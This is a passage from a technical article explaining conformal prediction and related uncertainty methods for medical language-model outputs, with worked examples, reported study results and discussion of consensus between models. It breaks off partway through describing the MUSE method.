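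Conformal prediction is easiest to apply when the possible answers form a closed list, such as the options of an exam question or the codes that health authorities use for causes of death. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* describes a system that returns a set of these codes for each certificate, with a coverage target of 90%, for a human coder to choose from. A diagnosis written in free text has no closed list of alternatives, so applying the method requires extra steps.

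### Choosing the cutoff

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in four steps:

1. Collect $m$ cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the model on each one and compute the score $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
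3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, return every answer $y$ for which $1 - p(y) \le \hat{q}$.

With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new patient whose four options have probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, the set contains the first two.

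The formula uses $m+1$ because the new patient counts as one more case. This matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth smallest score, because the ninth guarantees only 9/11, or 82%, coverage. With eight cases or fewer, $k$ is larger than $m$, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to return every possible answer.

Overconfident errors make the sets larger but do not lower their coverage. Suppose instead that the model gave the correct answer a probability of just 0.01 in two of the 19 calibration cases. The 18th smallest score is then 0.99, so any answer with a probability of at least 0.01 enters the set. The set for the same new patient now contains all four options.

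### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cases drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed set of records.

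Let $s_{\text{new}}$ be the score of the new patient's correct answer. Nobody knows this score when the set is due, but the correct answer is in the set exactly when $s_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}$. If the patients are exchangeable and the scoring rule is fixed in advance, the $m+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Assume that no two are equal. Then $s_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at or below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the $k$ smallest of all $m+1$ scores. Therefore

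$$P(\text{correct answer in set}) = \frac{k}{m+1} = \frac{\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{m+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the example this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Rounding up can raise coverage above the target, but by less than $1/(m+1)$. Ties between scores can only raise it further.

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise would work as a score, although the resulting sets would be useless. But the calibration cases and the new patient must get the same treatment. A hospital that first fits a temperature should therefore use separate labelled cases to fit it and to set the cutoff. It also must not drop calibration cases that the model got wrong. Vellore and Jha warn that such filtering breaks exchangeability. It would also make the cutoff too strict, because it would remove the highest scores.

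### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over new patients and over the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn, not the chance that a particular set contains the correct diagnosis. For example, suppose a more accurate model has a cutoff of 0.55, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.45. A patient whose four options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 gets an empty set, which cannot contain the correct diagnosis, even though the method still has 90% coverage.

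In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman lists the belief in "individualized uncertainty" first among the misreadings she found in medical papers. One example is a *Nature Medicine* commentary that starts from the uniqueness of each patient and recommends conformal prediction because it can produce "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is understandable because the prediction set does depend on the patient's details, but a 90% guarantee for every possible patient, known as conditional coverage, is impossible without assumptions about the data. A reader asked Hullman whether one could still say that a case "cannot be classified" at 90% confidence. She thought so, as long as nobody took this to mean that the true probability for that patient was known.

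The misreading also appears in work that recommends the method. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient for whom a conformal predictor at the 95% level returns diseases B and D. They write that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". That probability would be right for someone who knew only that the method had produced a set for a new patient. But a doctor has seen the set, and sets that contain exactly B and D may include the true disease more or less than 95% of the time. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a paper on skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal but then adds that the method gives an uncertainty bound "for each individual".

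The mistake could be dangerous when ruling out bleeding in the brain. If 5% of stroke patients have a bleed, a system could leave bleeding off the list for every one of them and still reach 95% coverage. The doctor would need a guarantee that holds for patients who do have a bleed. Vellore and Jha describe a version of the method that gives a separate guarantee for each diagnosis. It decides whether a diagnosis belongs in the set using only calibration cases with that diagnosis. Hullman also criticises the opposite error of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage. Conformal methods can also provide coverage for separate patient groups, within limits.

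She lists two further misreadings, both about patients who differ from the calibration cases. Some papers wrongly treat the score as a detector of unusual patients, and some wrongly suggest that newer variants stay valid in a changed population without further assumptions. The size of the calibration sample also matters. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that a guarantee averaged over possible calibration samples is of little practical use to someone with a single small one.

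Even a doctor who interprets the coverage guarantee correctly may find it hard to act on. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. For example, a doctor who would operate only if the probability of cancer is above 2/3 learns little from a set that contains both cancer and a harmless mole, because the probability of cancer could be 20% or 80%. Printing the model's probabilities next to the answers, as in the skin lesion example, would help only if those probabilities were calibrated, which coverage does not ensure.

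### Two ways to score an answer

The score $1 - p(y)$ is called LAC, for least ambiguous classifier, after the 2016 paper *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover easy groups of cases too often and hard ones too rarely.

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed a score to spread coverage more evenly. In adaptive prediction sets (APS), the score of an answer is the total probability of all answers at least as probable as itself:

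$$s(x,y) = \sum_{y':\, p(y') \ge p(y)} p(y')$$

Options with probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08 have APS scores of 0.58, 0.79, 0.92 and 1. Calibration works as before, but the cutoff differs because the scores are on a different scale. The table compares the two methods on three patients, assuming cutoffs of 0.85 for LAC and 0.95 for APS.

| Model's probabilities | Answers in LAC set | Answers in APS set |
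|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58, 0.21, 0.13, 0.08 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11, 0.09 | 1 | 6 |

The third patient is the hardest, yet LAC returns a single answer, as it does for the first. It does so because only one of the seven options has a probability of at least 0.15. The model gives that option a probability of only 0.30, so a doctor who took a short list as a sign of confidence would be misled. APS returns six of the seven options.

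If the model's probabilities were perfect, APS (with a random adjustment that makes coverage exact) would give the smallest sets that achieve the target for every kind of case, according to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). With imperfect probabilities, APS can cover hard cases more often than needed and easy ones less often. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports a test with a 90% target in which APS sets of 101 to 1,000 labels contained the truth 97% of the time. The paper's own variant, RAPS, penalizes large sets and came closer to even coverage. LAC and APS both satisfy the marginal guarantee, so a hospital could not choose between them by testing average coverage. It would have to compare the sizes of their sets and check coverage separately for small and large ones.

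### When some misses are worse than others

Ordinary coverage counts every miss equally, whether the list leaves out a melanoma or a wart. Conformal risk control replaces the count of misses with a loss between 0 and 1, which the user chooses. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the lists longer as it increases, and let $\ell_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

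$$\frac{1}{m+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss for that patient is then at most $\alpha$.

With 19 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, the total loss on those cases can be at most 1. If every miss has a loss of 1, this allows one miss in 19, which gives the same cutoff as before. If a missed cancer has a loss of 1 and a missed harmless condition has a loss of 0.2, it allows either one missed cancer or five missed harmless conditions. The loss can also be the fraction of true labels that the list leaves out, an example in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026). That would suit a patient with three diseases at once. The guarantee is still an average, so if cancer is rare, a system could miss most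 cancers and stay within the limit. The hospital therefore has to consider how common the disease is when choosing the losses and $\alpha$.

A longer list must never increase the loss. The share of wrong answers on the list can break this rule, because it may rise as the list grows. The original paper, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), proves that without the rule the expected loss can exceed $\alpha$ by almost any amount up to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that leaving out one case should not change the chosen setting much. The method is automatically stable for losses that follow the rule, but for other losses the user has to establish stability in another way.

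### Sets and the option to abstain

A model can express doubt by returning a long list of answers or by declining to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested both on medical exam questions. They took 1,007 questions from MedQA, a collection based on licensing exams, and 200 at each of five difficulty levels from AMBOSS, a private question bank.

Each question had four versions. The first was the original, and the second added an option to abstain at a random position. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact most needed to answer correctly and rewrote the question without it. The fourth made both changes. The models, all now old, were open ones with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. The team could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release their token probabilities. The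 team aimed for 90% coverage, used 30% of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest.

The table gives average LAC set sizes for four of the models on MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Original (5 options) | Abstain option added (6) | Key fact removed (5) | Both (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
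| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that adding an option to abstain raises uncertainty far more than removing a key fact does. That is true of Qwen2.5-7B and of the typical model in the study, but the comparison is not quite fair, because an extra option lengthens the list of candidates and so enlarges the sets somewhat even if uncertainty stays the same. Phi-4's sets contained 41% of the options on the original questions and 42% after the abstain option was added, while removing the key fact raised the share to 54%. For the three more accurate models in the table, the missing fact enlarged the sets by more than the extra option did, as a measure of uncertainty should.

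GPT-4.1's sets grew when the fact was missing, but it never abstained on any version. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38% of the original questions, all of which had an answer, and on 49% of those with a missing fact, so it did not distinguish well between the two. The team also had people judge a sample of 50 questions answered by Qwen models. Of the 49 altered questions with a judgement, 38 called for abstention. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two others, which gives a precision of 71% and a recall of 13%. The sample is small, but the low recall is a poor result for a safety feature. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference.

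This does not show that a hospital could rely on set size to catch incomplete records. The team appears to have chosen a new cutoff for each version of the questions, so the cutoff for altered questions came from other altered questions. A hospital that set its cutoff on complete records would have no coverage guarantee for incomplete ones. The team also reports that larger sets go with lower accuracy, but this correlation is across models and test conditions. It does not show that a given model returns larger sets on the questions it gets wrong.

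The choice of score strongly affected the size of the sets. On the original MedQA questions, GPT-4.1's APS sets contained 4.55 of the five options on average, compared with 1.94 for LAC. This is probably because the model was overconfident. If a model gives its first choice a probability close to 1, the APS scores of all the other options fall just below 1. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 18% of the questions, so the cutoff had to be high enough to include many correct answers in that narrow range, and this also included most of the wrong options. The gap was smaller for Phi-4, whose sets averaged 2.90 options with APS and 2.06 with LAC.

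The paper's tables list accuracy, set size and abstention, but not the sets' actual coverage. In several runs, including some of Qwen3-32B's, every set contained exactly one answer and accuracy was about 17%. If that answer was the model's first choice, coverage was also about 17% instead of the guaranteed 90%. These runs probably failed for a technical reason. The guarantee does not rule out software errors, so anyone who uses the method should also check how often the sets contain the correct answer.

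## Guarantees for free-text answers

A multiple-choice exam question lists the possible answers, but a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis gets free text. Split conformal prediction needs the model's probability for the correct answer, which is hard to obtain in free text. A model can call the same disease "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" or "acute MI", and it divides its probability among these and countless longer wordings. No program can add up the probabilities of all these wordings, or compare every possible text with the cutoff. If researchers consider only the answers the model has written, the correct diagnosis may not be among them.

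One solution is to collect answers until the list probably contains an acceptable one. Another is to keep a single answer and delete its doubtful parts.

### Sampling until the list is long enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the list one answer at a time:

1. Draw an answer from the model at random.
2. Add it to the list, unless the model gave it a very low probability or it is too similar to an answer already there.
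3. Score the list as a whole. Stop if the score is high enough or if the model has already given 20 answers. Otherwise, draw again.

To see how many draws this might take, suppose that every draw has the same chance $p$ of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that $k$ draws are all unacceptable is $(1-p)^k$, so 90% coverage requires

$$k \ge \frac{\log 0.10}{\log(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.4, five draws are enough, but if it is 0.05, the model needs 45, which is more than the limit. Because $p$ varies between patients and is unknown for a new one, the team uses labelled cases to set three thresholds: the lowest allowed probability, the highest allowed similarity and the list score at which to stop.

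The method tries many combinations of thresholds and counts the misses, which are lists without an acceptable answer. A combination qualifies only if a system whose true miss rate was above the tolerated rate would be unlikely to produce so few misses. For example, suppose a hospital tests one combination on 100 labelled cases and tolerates a miss rate of 10%. A system that misses 10% of the time has a 2.4% chance of four misses or fewer, and a 5.8% chance of five or fewer. To be 95% sure, the hospital can accept at most four misses, whereas split conformal prediction would accept nine.

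The stricter rule gives a stronger guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated miss rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration sample, then

$$P\Bigl(P(\text{list contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration cases}) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

A hospital with a single calibration sample can therefore be 95% sure that its own system covers at least 90% of new patients from the same population. Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration samples.

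The team tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using older models. The average miss rate never exceeded the tolerance. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. For X-ray reports, the guarantee therefore covers whether these labels match, and a radiologist might judge a report differently.

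### Grouping answers by meaning

Quach and colleagues measure similarity by shared words. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, so both can stay on the list. "Fracture of the left hip" and "fracture of the right hip" share all but one word, so the method may discard one of them. This does not break the guarantee, because the calibration counts any resulting misses, but it makes the list less useful to a doctor.

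Newer methods compare meanings instead. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, has the model restate each question in five ways and answer each version ten times. A program turns the 50 answers into vectors and groups those that lie close together. In a simplified example, 30 answers mean pneumonia, 12 heart failure and 8 a blood clot in the lung. The groups' shares are 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The score of a diagnosis is the total share of the groups ahead of it, so if the patient has heart failure, the score is 0.60. Calibration then works much as it does for a multiple-choice question. (Azizi also adjusts the cutoff for each question's uncertainty, but this hardly changed the size of the sets.)

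A program also has to decide whether an answer means the same as the correct one. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) by default accept an answer if its sentence similarity to the correct one is at least 0.7. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes might pass this test as the same answer, although they need different treatment. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that loose definitions of correctness can let incomplete or misleading answers count as correct. A hospital should therefore have clinicians check a sample of the program's decisions before trusting the coverage figure.

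### The ceiling on coverage

Suppose a model gives 20 answers for each of 100 patients, and the correct diagnosis is among them for 80 patients. A list of all 20 answers covers 80% of patients, and removing answers cannot increase coverage. No score or cutoff for choosing among these answers can therefore reach a 90% target.

In the hospital example, the correct answer is among the samples for 80% of patients, a share Azizi calls matchability. Some earlier methods assume that the correct answer is always among the samples. If the hospital calibrates only on patients for whom this is true, it can guarantee 90% coverage for such patients, but the guarantee for a new patient is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

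Li and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable miss rate from the calibration cases. Let $l_i$ be 1 if none of the answers sampled for case $i$ is correct, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ calibration cases, their estimate is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i$$

If 20 of 99 cases have no correct answer, this is 20/100, or 20%. The rule for choosing the cutoff adds one more possible miss for the new patient, so the lowest target it can meet in practice is 21%.

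Azizi measured the ceiling for three small open models on six sets of short, non-medical questions. The table gives the share of test questions whose correct answer was among the 50 samples.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 88% | 94% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| OpenNQ (factual questions) | 70% | 73% | 56% |
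| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 67% | 73% | 63% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 37% | 34% | 21% |

Only two of the 18 ceilings were above the 90% target. Except on AmbigInst, the prediction sets' coverage always equaled the ceiling. A small set did not indicate reliability, because a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer also produces a small set. Gemma's sets for SimpleQA averaged 1.66 answers but included a correct one for only 21% of the questions.

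A larger model raised the ceiling only a little, from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B across all the questions. More samples also help, but Li and colleagues found that each additional sample raised the ceiling by less. In some of their tests, open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answered two sets of medical exam questions with the answer options removed. On these questions, as on other subjects, the coverage guarantee generally failed when the target was stricter than the estimated limit and held otherwise.

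Frontier models probably have higher ceilings, but neither team tested any. Older results from radiology suggest that a few extra guesses may add little. In *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, three models from 2024 gave their top three diagnoses for 324 quiz cases. Each model's three diagnoses included the correct one in 41% to 62% of cases, only seven or eight percentage points more often than its top diagnosis was correct.

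A system can also warn that the correct answer may be missing from its list. Azizi trained a detector to do this and tested it on 29 combinations of model and question set. It flagged 46% of the questions, and the correct answer was missing for 57% of those. If a correct warning counts as a success, "coverage" rises to 92%. For a doctor, this is a much weaker guarantee than a 92% chance that the diagnosis is on the list.

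### The first differential

The ceiling may be lowest early in a medical examination, when a list of possible diagnoses would be most useful. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, from the first differential diagnosis to treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with optional reasoning settings switched off. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. But failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

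For that figure, an answer failed if it left out any expected disease or included one that did not belong, so the true disease was not necessarily missing from 80% of the lists. On another accuracy measure in the study, which appears to give partial credit, questions about the differential still scored about 21 percentage points below questions about the final diagnosis.

Conformal coverage is a weaker standard than the one Rao and colleagues used. A list that contains the true disease but none of the dangerous alternatives counts as covered, although it is a poor differential. A hospital could instead accept only answers that name every disease worth ruling out, but this would lower the ceiling. It could also use conformal risk control to limit the average share of these diseases that the list leaves out.

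Rao and colleagues think the models settle on a single diagnosis too early. If so, repeated samples at the start of an examination would mostly name the same disease, and the ceiling would be low. The researchers ran each case only three times, too few to measure this. Reasoning might also improve the lists, so the results may understate what these models can do.

### Removing doubtful claims

A prediction set of full radiology reports would be tedious to read, since the reports may differ in only one or two findings. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep one answer and make it less specific until it is probably true. "The patient has pneumonia" is true whether the cause is a virus or a bacterium. The vague sentence therefore works like a prediction set that contains all the more specific diagnoses. To make an answer vaguer, the method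 removes claims from it:

1. Have a model split the answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim, for example by the share of five further answers that also contain it.
3. Do the same for the calibration answers, and have people mark each claim as true or false. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest recorded score as the cutoff, with $k$ computed as for ordinary split conformal prediction.
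5. In a new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the cutoff, and join the rest into a text.

Suppose the recorded scores for nine calibration answers are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means the answer has no false claims. For a target of 80%, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.6. Applying this cutoff to a new X-ray report might remove half its claims.

| Claim in the new report | Share of further answers that contain it | Result |
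|---|---|---|
| The heart is enlarged | 1.0 | Kept |
| There is fluid around the lungs | 0.8 | Kept |
| There is pneumonia in the right lung | 0.6 | Deleted |
| A rib is broken | 0.2 | Deleted |

If the reports are exchangeable, at least 80% of new ones will contain only true claims after this filtering. The reasoning is the same as before, since filtering removes every false claim from a report whenever the highest-scoring one is at or below the cutoff. The claims don't have to match a list of known diagnoses, but people have to judge every claim in the calibration reports.

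Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and judged the claims themselves. Before filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were entirely true. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half the claims. On questions typed into Google, filtering removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain. With just 25 calibration answers, the share of correct answers varied across calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a hospital would want more calibration answers.

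### Scores without token probabilities

Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims without token probabilities, either by counting how often a claim appeared in further samples or by prompting GPT-4 for a confidence score. Counting gave the more promising results. Azizi's method also needs only sampled answers. Such methods can therefore be used with commercial models whose developers keep token probabilities secret.

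A better score makes the prediction set smaller or leaves more of the answer intact, while the coverage guarantee stays the same. Li and colleagues combined token probabilities with agreement among samples, then tried several versions of the score. Coverage stayed about the same across versions, but the average set size changed noticeably.

Quach and colleagues compared scores based on token probabilities with one that only counts the draws. On trivia questions, averaged over a range of targets, the probability-based scores gave lists less than half as long as counting did. On longer texts the lists were of similar length, but the best probability-based score wasted fewer draws. Counting draws is a weak baseline because it ignores what the answers say, so these results do not show that token probabilities are better than agreement among samples.

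The usefulness of token probabilities also depends on how researchers use them. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compared how well six scores found false claims by Mistral-7B. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random scoring gets roughly the share of claims that are false. Random scoring got 0.19, perplexity 0.26 and the best method 0.36. The best method is designed to count uncertainty about the claim itself but not about its wording. All of these results were far from perfect, and the comparison did not include agreement among samples. Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked answers to exam questions better than stated percentages did, but this may not carry over to the claims in a medical report.

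### A different cutoff for each question

Mohri and Hashimoto use one cutoff for every prompt, which can be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested this method on eight topics, with a target of 80% of answers being entirely true after filtering. For Mistral-7B, the share was 86% on inventions but 73% on landmarks. For Gemma-3-12B, it was only 65% on artworks.

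The adaptive method uses some of the labelled prompts to train a small network to predict from a new prompt how strict the cutoff should be. It then divides each claim's score by this prediction and calibrates one cutoff for the rescaled scores on separate cases. The average guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, and accurate predictions also bring coverage closer to the target within each topic.

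They also tested a 2024 method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, which improves the claim scores and enforces coverage for groups the user defines in advance. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The last row is the average distance from the 80% target across all eight topics.

| | One cutoff | Adaptive | Cherian and colleagues | Separate cutoff per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 80.1% |
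| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| Average distance, in points | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Separate cutoffs are simpler and came closest to the target, but they require the hospital to know the relevant groups and have enough labelled cases for each. The adaptive method is useful when the groups are unknown. However, its results varied more between random splits of the data than those of the single cutoff, and the topics were not medical.

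### True but empty answers

An answer with every claim deleted contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the cutoff can be high enough to leave an answer uninformative or empty. Suppose that two of the nine calibration answers in the example each contain a false claim that appears in all five further samples. The eighth smallest recorded score is then 1.0, and no claim can score higher, so the method deletes every claim in every new answer.

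Long answers are especially likely to lose many of their claims because the guarantee requires every remaining claim to be true. If an answer has 20 claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Without a score that separates true claims from false ones, the method could keep at most four claims for an 80% chance that all of them are true.

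Rubashevskii and colleagues' results support the objection. At the 80% target, the single cutoff deleted 82% of Mistral-7B's correct claims and 81% of Gemma-3-12B's. The adaptive method deleted almost as many. GPT-4o, which judged the claims, sometimes marked correct ones as false. This made the cutoff stricter and may explain part of the loss. The filtered answers still averaged about four or five claims, so most were probably not empty. But the filter could delete a correct warning about a drug interaction that a doctor needed, while keeping four facts that were already in the patient's record.

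Mohri and Hashimoto reply that, at the 80% target, most of GPT-4's biographies lost about half their claims but remained informative, so their method did not reach the target by removing every claim from the difficult answers. The difference between the studies fits the explanation in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) that the result depends on how many claims are false to begin with and how well the score identifies them. A stronger model or access to reliable documents would therefore help. Relaxing the guarantee to require only a given share of the claims to be true helped little in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests.

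Another reply is to stop deleting claims after the answer is written. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates the distribution from which the model draws its answers. Xu and colleagues have the model say "I don't know" when its uncertainty is above a cutoff, and estimate how often its remaining answers are correct. For example, suppose that a model would get 60% of all questions right and answers only the half about which it is least uncertain. If that half includes 70% of its correct answers, the share correct among the questions it answers is

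$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.5} = 0.84$$

Their formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, so the result is only approximate for small samples. With their method, the model got an average of 75% of the questions it answered right across six datasets. For a diagnosis with a single claim, filtering is equivalent to abstaining, and an explicit "I don't know" is more useful to a doctor than a true sentence that omits the diagnosis.

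## Using agreement between models as confidence

Supporters of model consensus argue that agreement between models built by different companies is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between samples from one model. They reason that one model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, while models from different companies may make different mistakes.

### Why one model may not be enough

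*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model is consistently wrong. Fifty-three students put graduate-level science questions to models from the now-old GPT-4.1 family and drew 50 answers to each question. In 77% of the runs with GPT-4.1, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, every student who tried GPT-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer, so drawing more samples would hardly have helped. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the questions, which would inflate these figures. The students also asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the error rate of GPT-4.1-mini's consistent answers fell from 39% to 28%. In a smaller test, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's consistent answers were wrong.

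Repeated sampling may not improve the answers either. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026) compared each model's first answer with a majority vote over up to 20 answers. On 94 cases, voting made no significant difference for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct diagnoses from 46 to 52.

Consensus is also practical because, like self-consistency, it needs only the text of the answers, and because doctors already know the idea as a second opinion. Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025) compare it to having several radiologists review a difficult case in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*. Their system marks a diagnosis as reliable when two models agree and sends the case to a person when they disagree.

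### The ideal case

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model.

The models are unanimously wrong on only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the questions. When they are unanimous, the chance that they are right is

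$$\frac{0.512}{0.512 + 0.008} = 0.985$$

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 2 to 1 | 48% | 80% |

A split vote is only as reliable as a single model because two opposing votes cancel out. If a hospital referred every split vote to a doctor, the models would answer 52% of its questions, with an error rate of 1.5%. Unanimity has an AUROC of 0.75 as a confidence signal for the majority answer.

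Agreement would be stronger evidence with more possible answers. If there are four options and each model's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones, the models rarely choose the same wrong option, so a unanimous answer is right 99.8% of the time.

The 98.5% is an average over "yes" and "no" answers. If 10% of patients have a disease, and each model is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, a unanimous "yes" is right 88% of the time. So a doctor would have to consider how common the disease is even when all three models agree.

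All these figures assume that the models' errors are independent. If the three models always failed on the same questions, they would always be unanimous but still right only 80% of the time. Full independence is unlikely because models learn from overlapping text, and Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some errors.

### Turning agreement into a number

The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of models that gave the most common answer. It is not a calibrated probability. In the ideal case, a vote share of 67% corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. A hospital with labelled cases could correct the vote share with the same methods used to correct a stated percentage. The vote share also gives a barely confident model as much weight as a nearly certain one.

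Averaging the models' stated confidence takes this into account. For a yes-or-no question, a "no" at 80% confidence counts as a "yes" at 20%. If three models give pneumonia probabilities of 95%, 95% and 20%, the average is 70%. The average is also 70% if all three give 70%, so it doesn't show how much the models agree. If the models are overconfident, the average may be too.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the disagreement that the average hides. It uses entropy, which is highest for a probability of 50% and zero for 0% or 100%:

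$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The divergence between two probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two predictions is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0% and the other 100%. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) uses the average divergence between each prediction and the mean of all predictions. This average is 0.12 for the models at 95%, 95% and 20%, and 0 for the three models at 70%.

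Their method, MUSE, uses the divergence to decide which predictions to include in the average. They ask each model the same yes-or-no question ten times and take the share of "yes" answers as its probability. They also resample these answers to get further estimates from the same model. The greedy version of MUSE then works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions by their distance from 50% and start with the most confident one.
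2. Add the next most confident prediction and recompute the average divergence.
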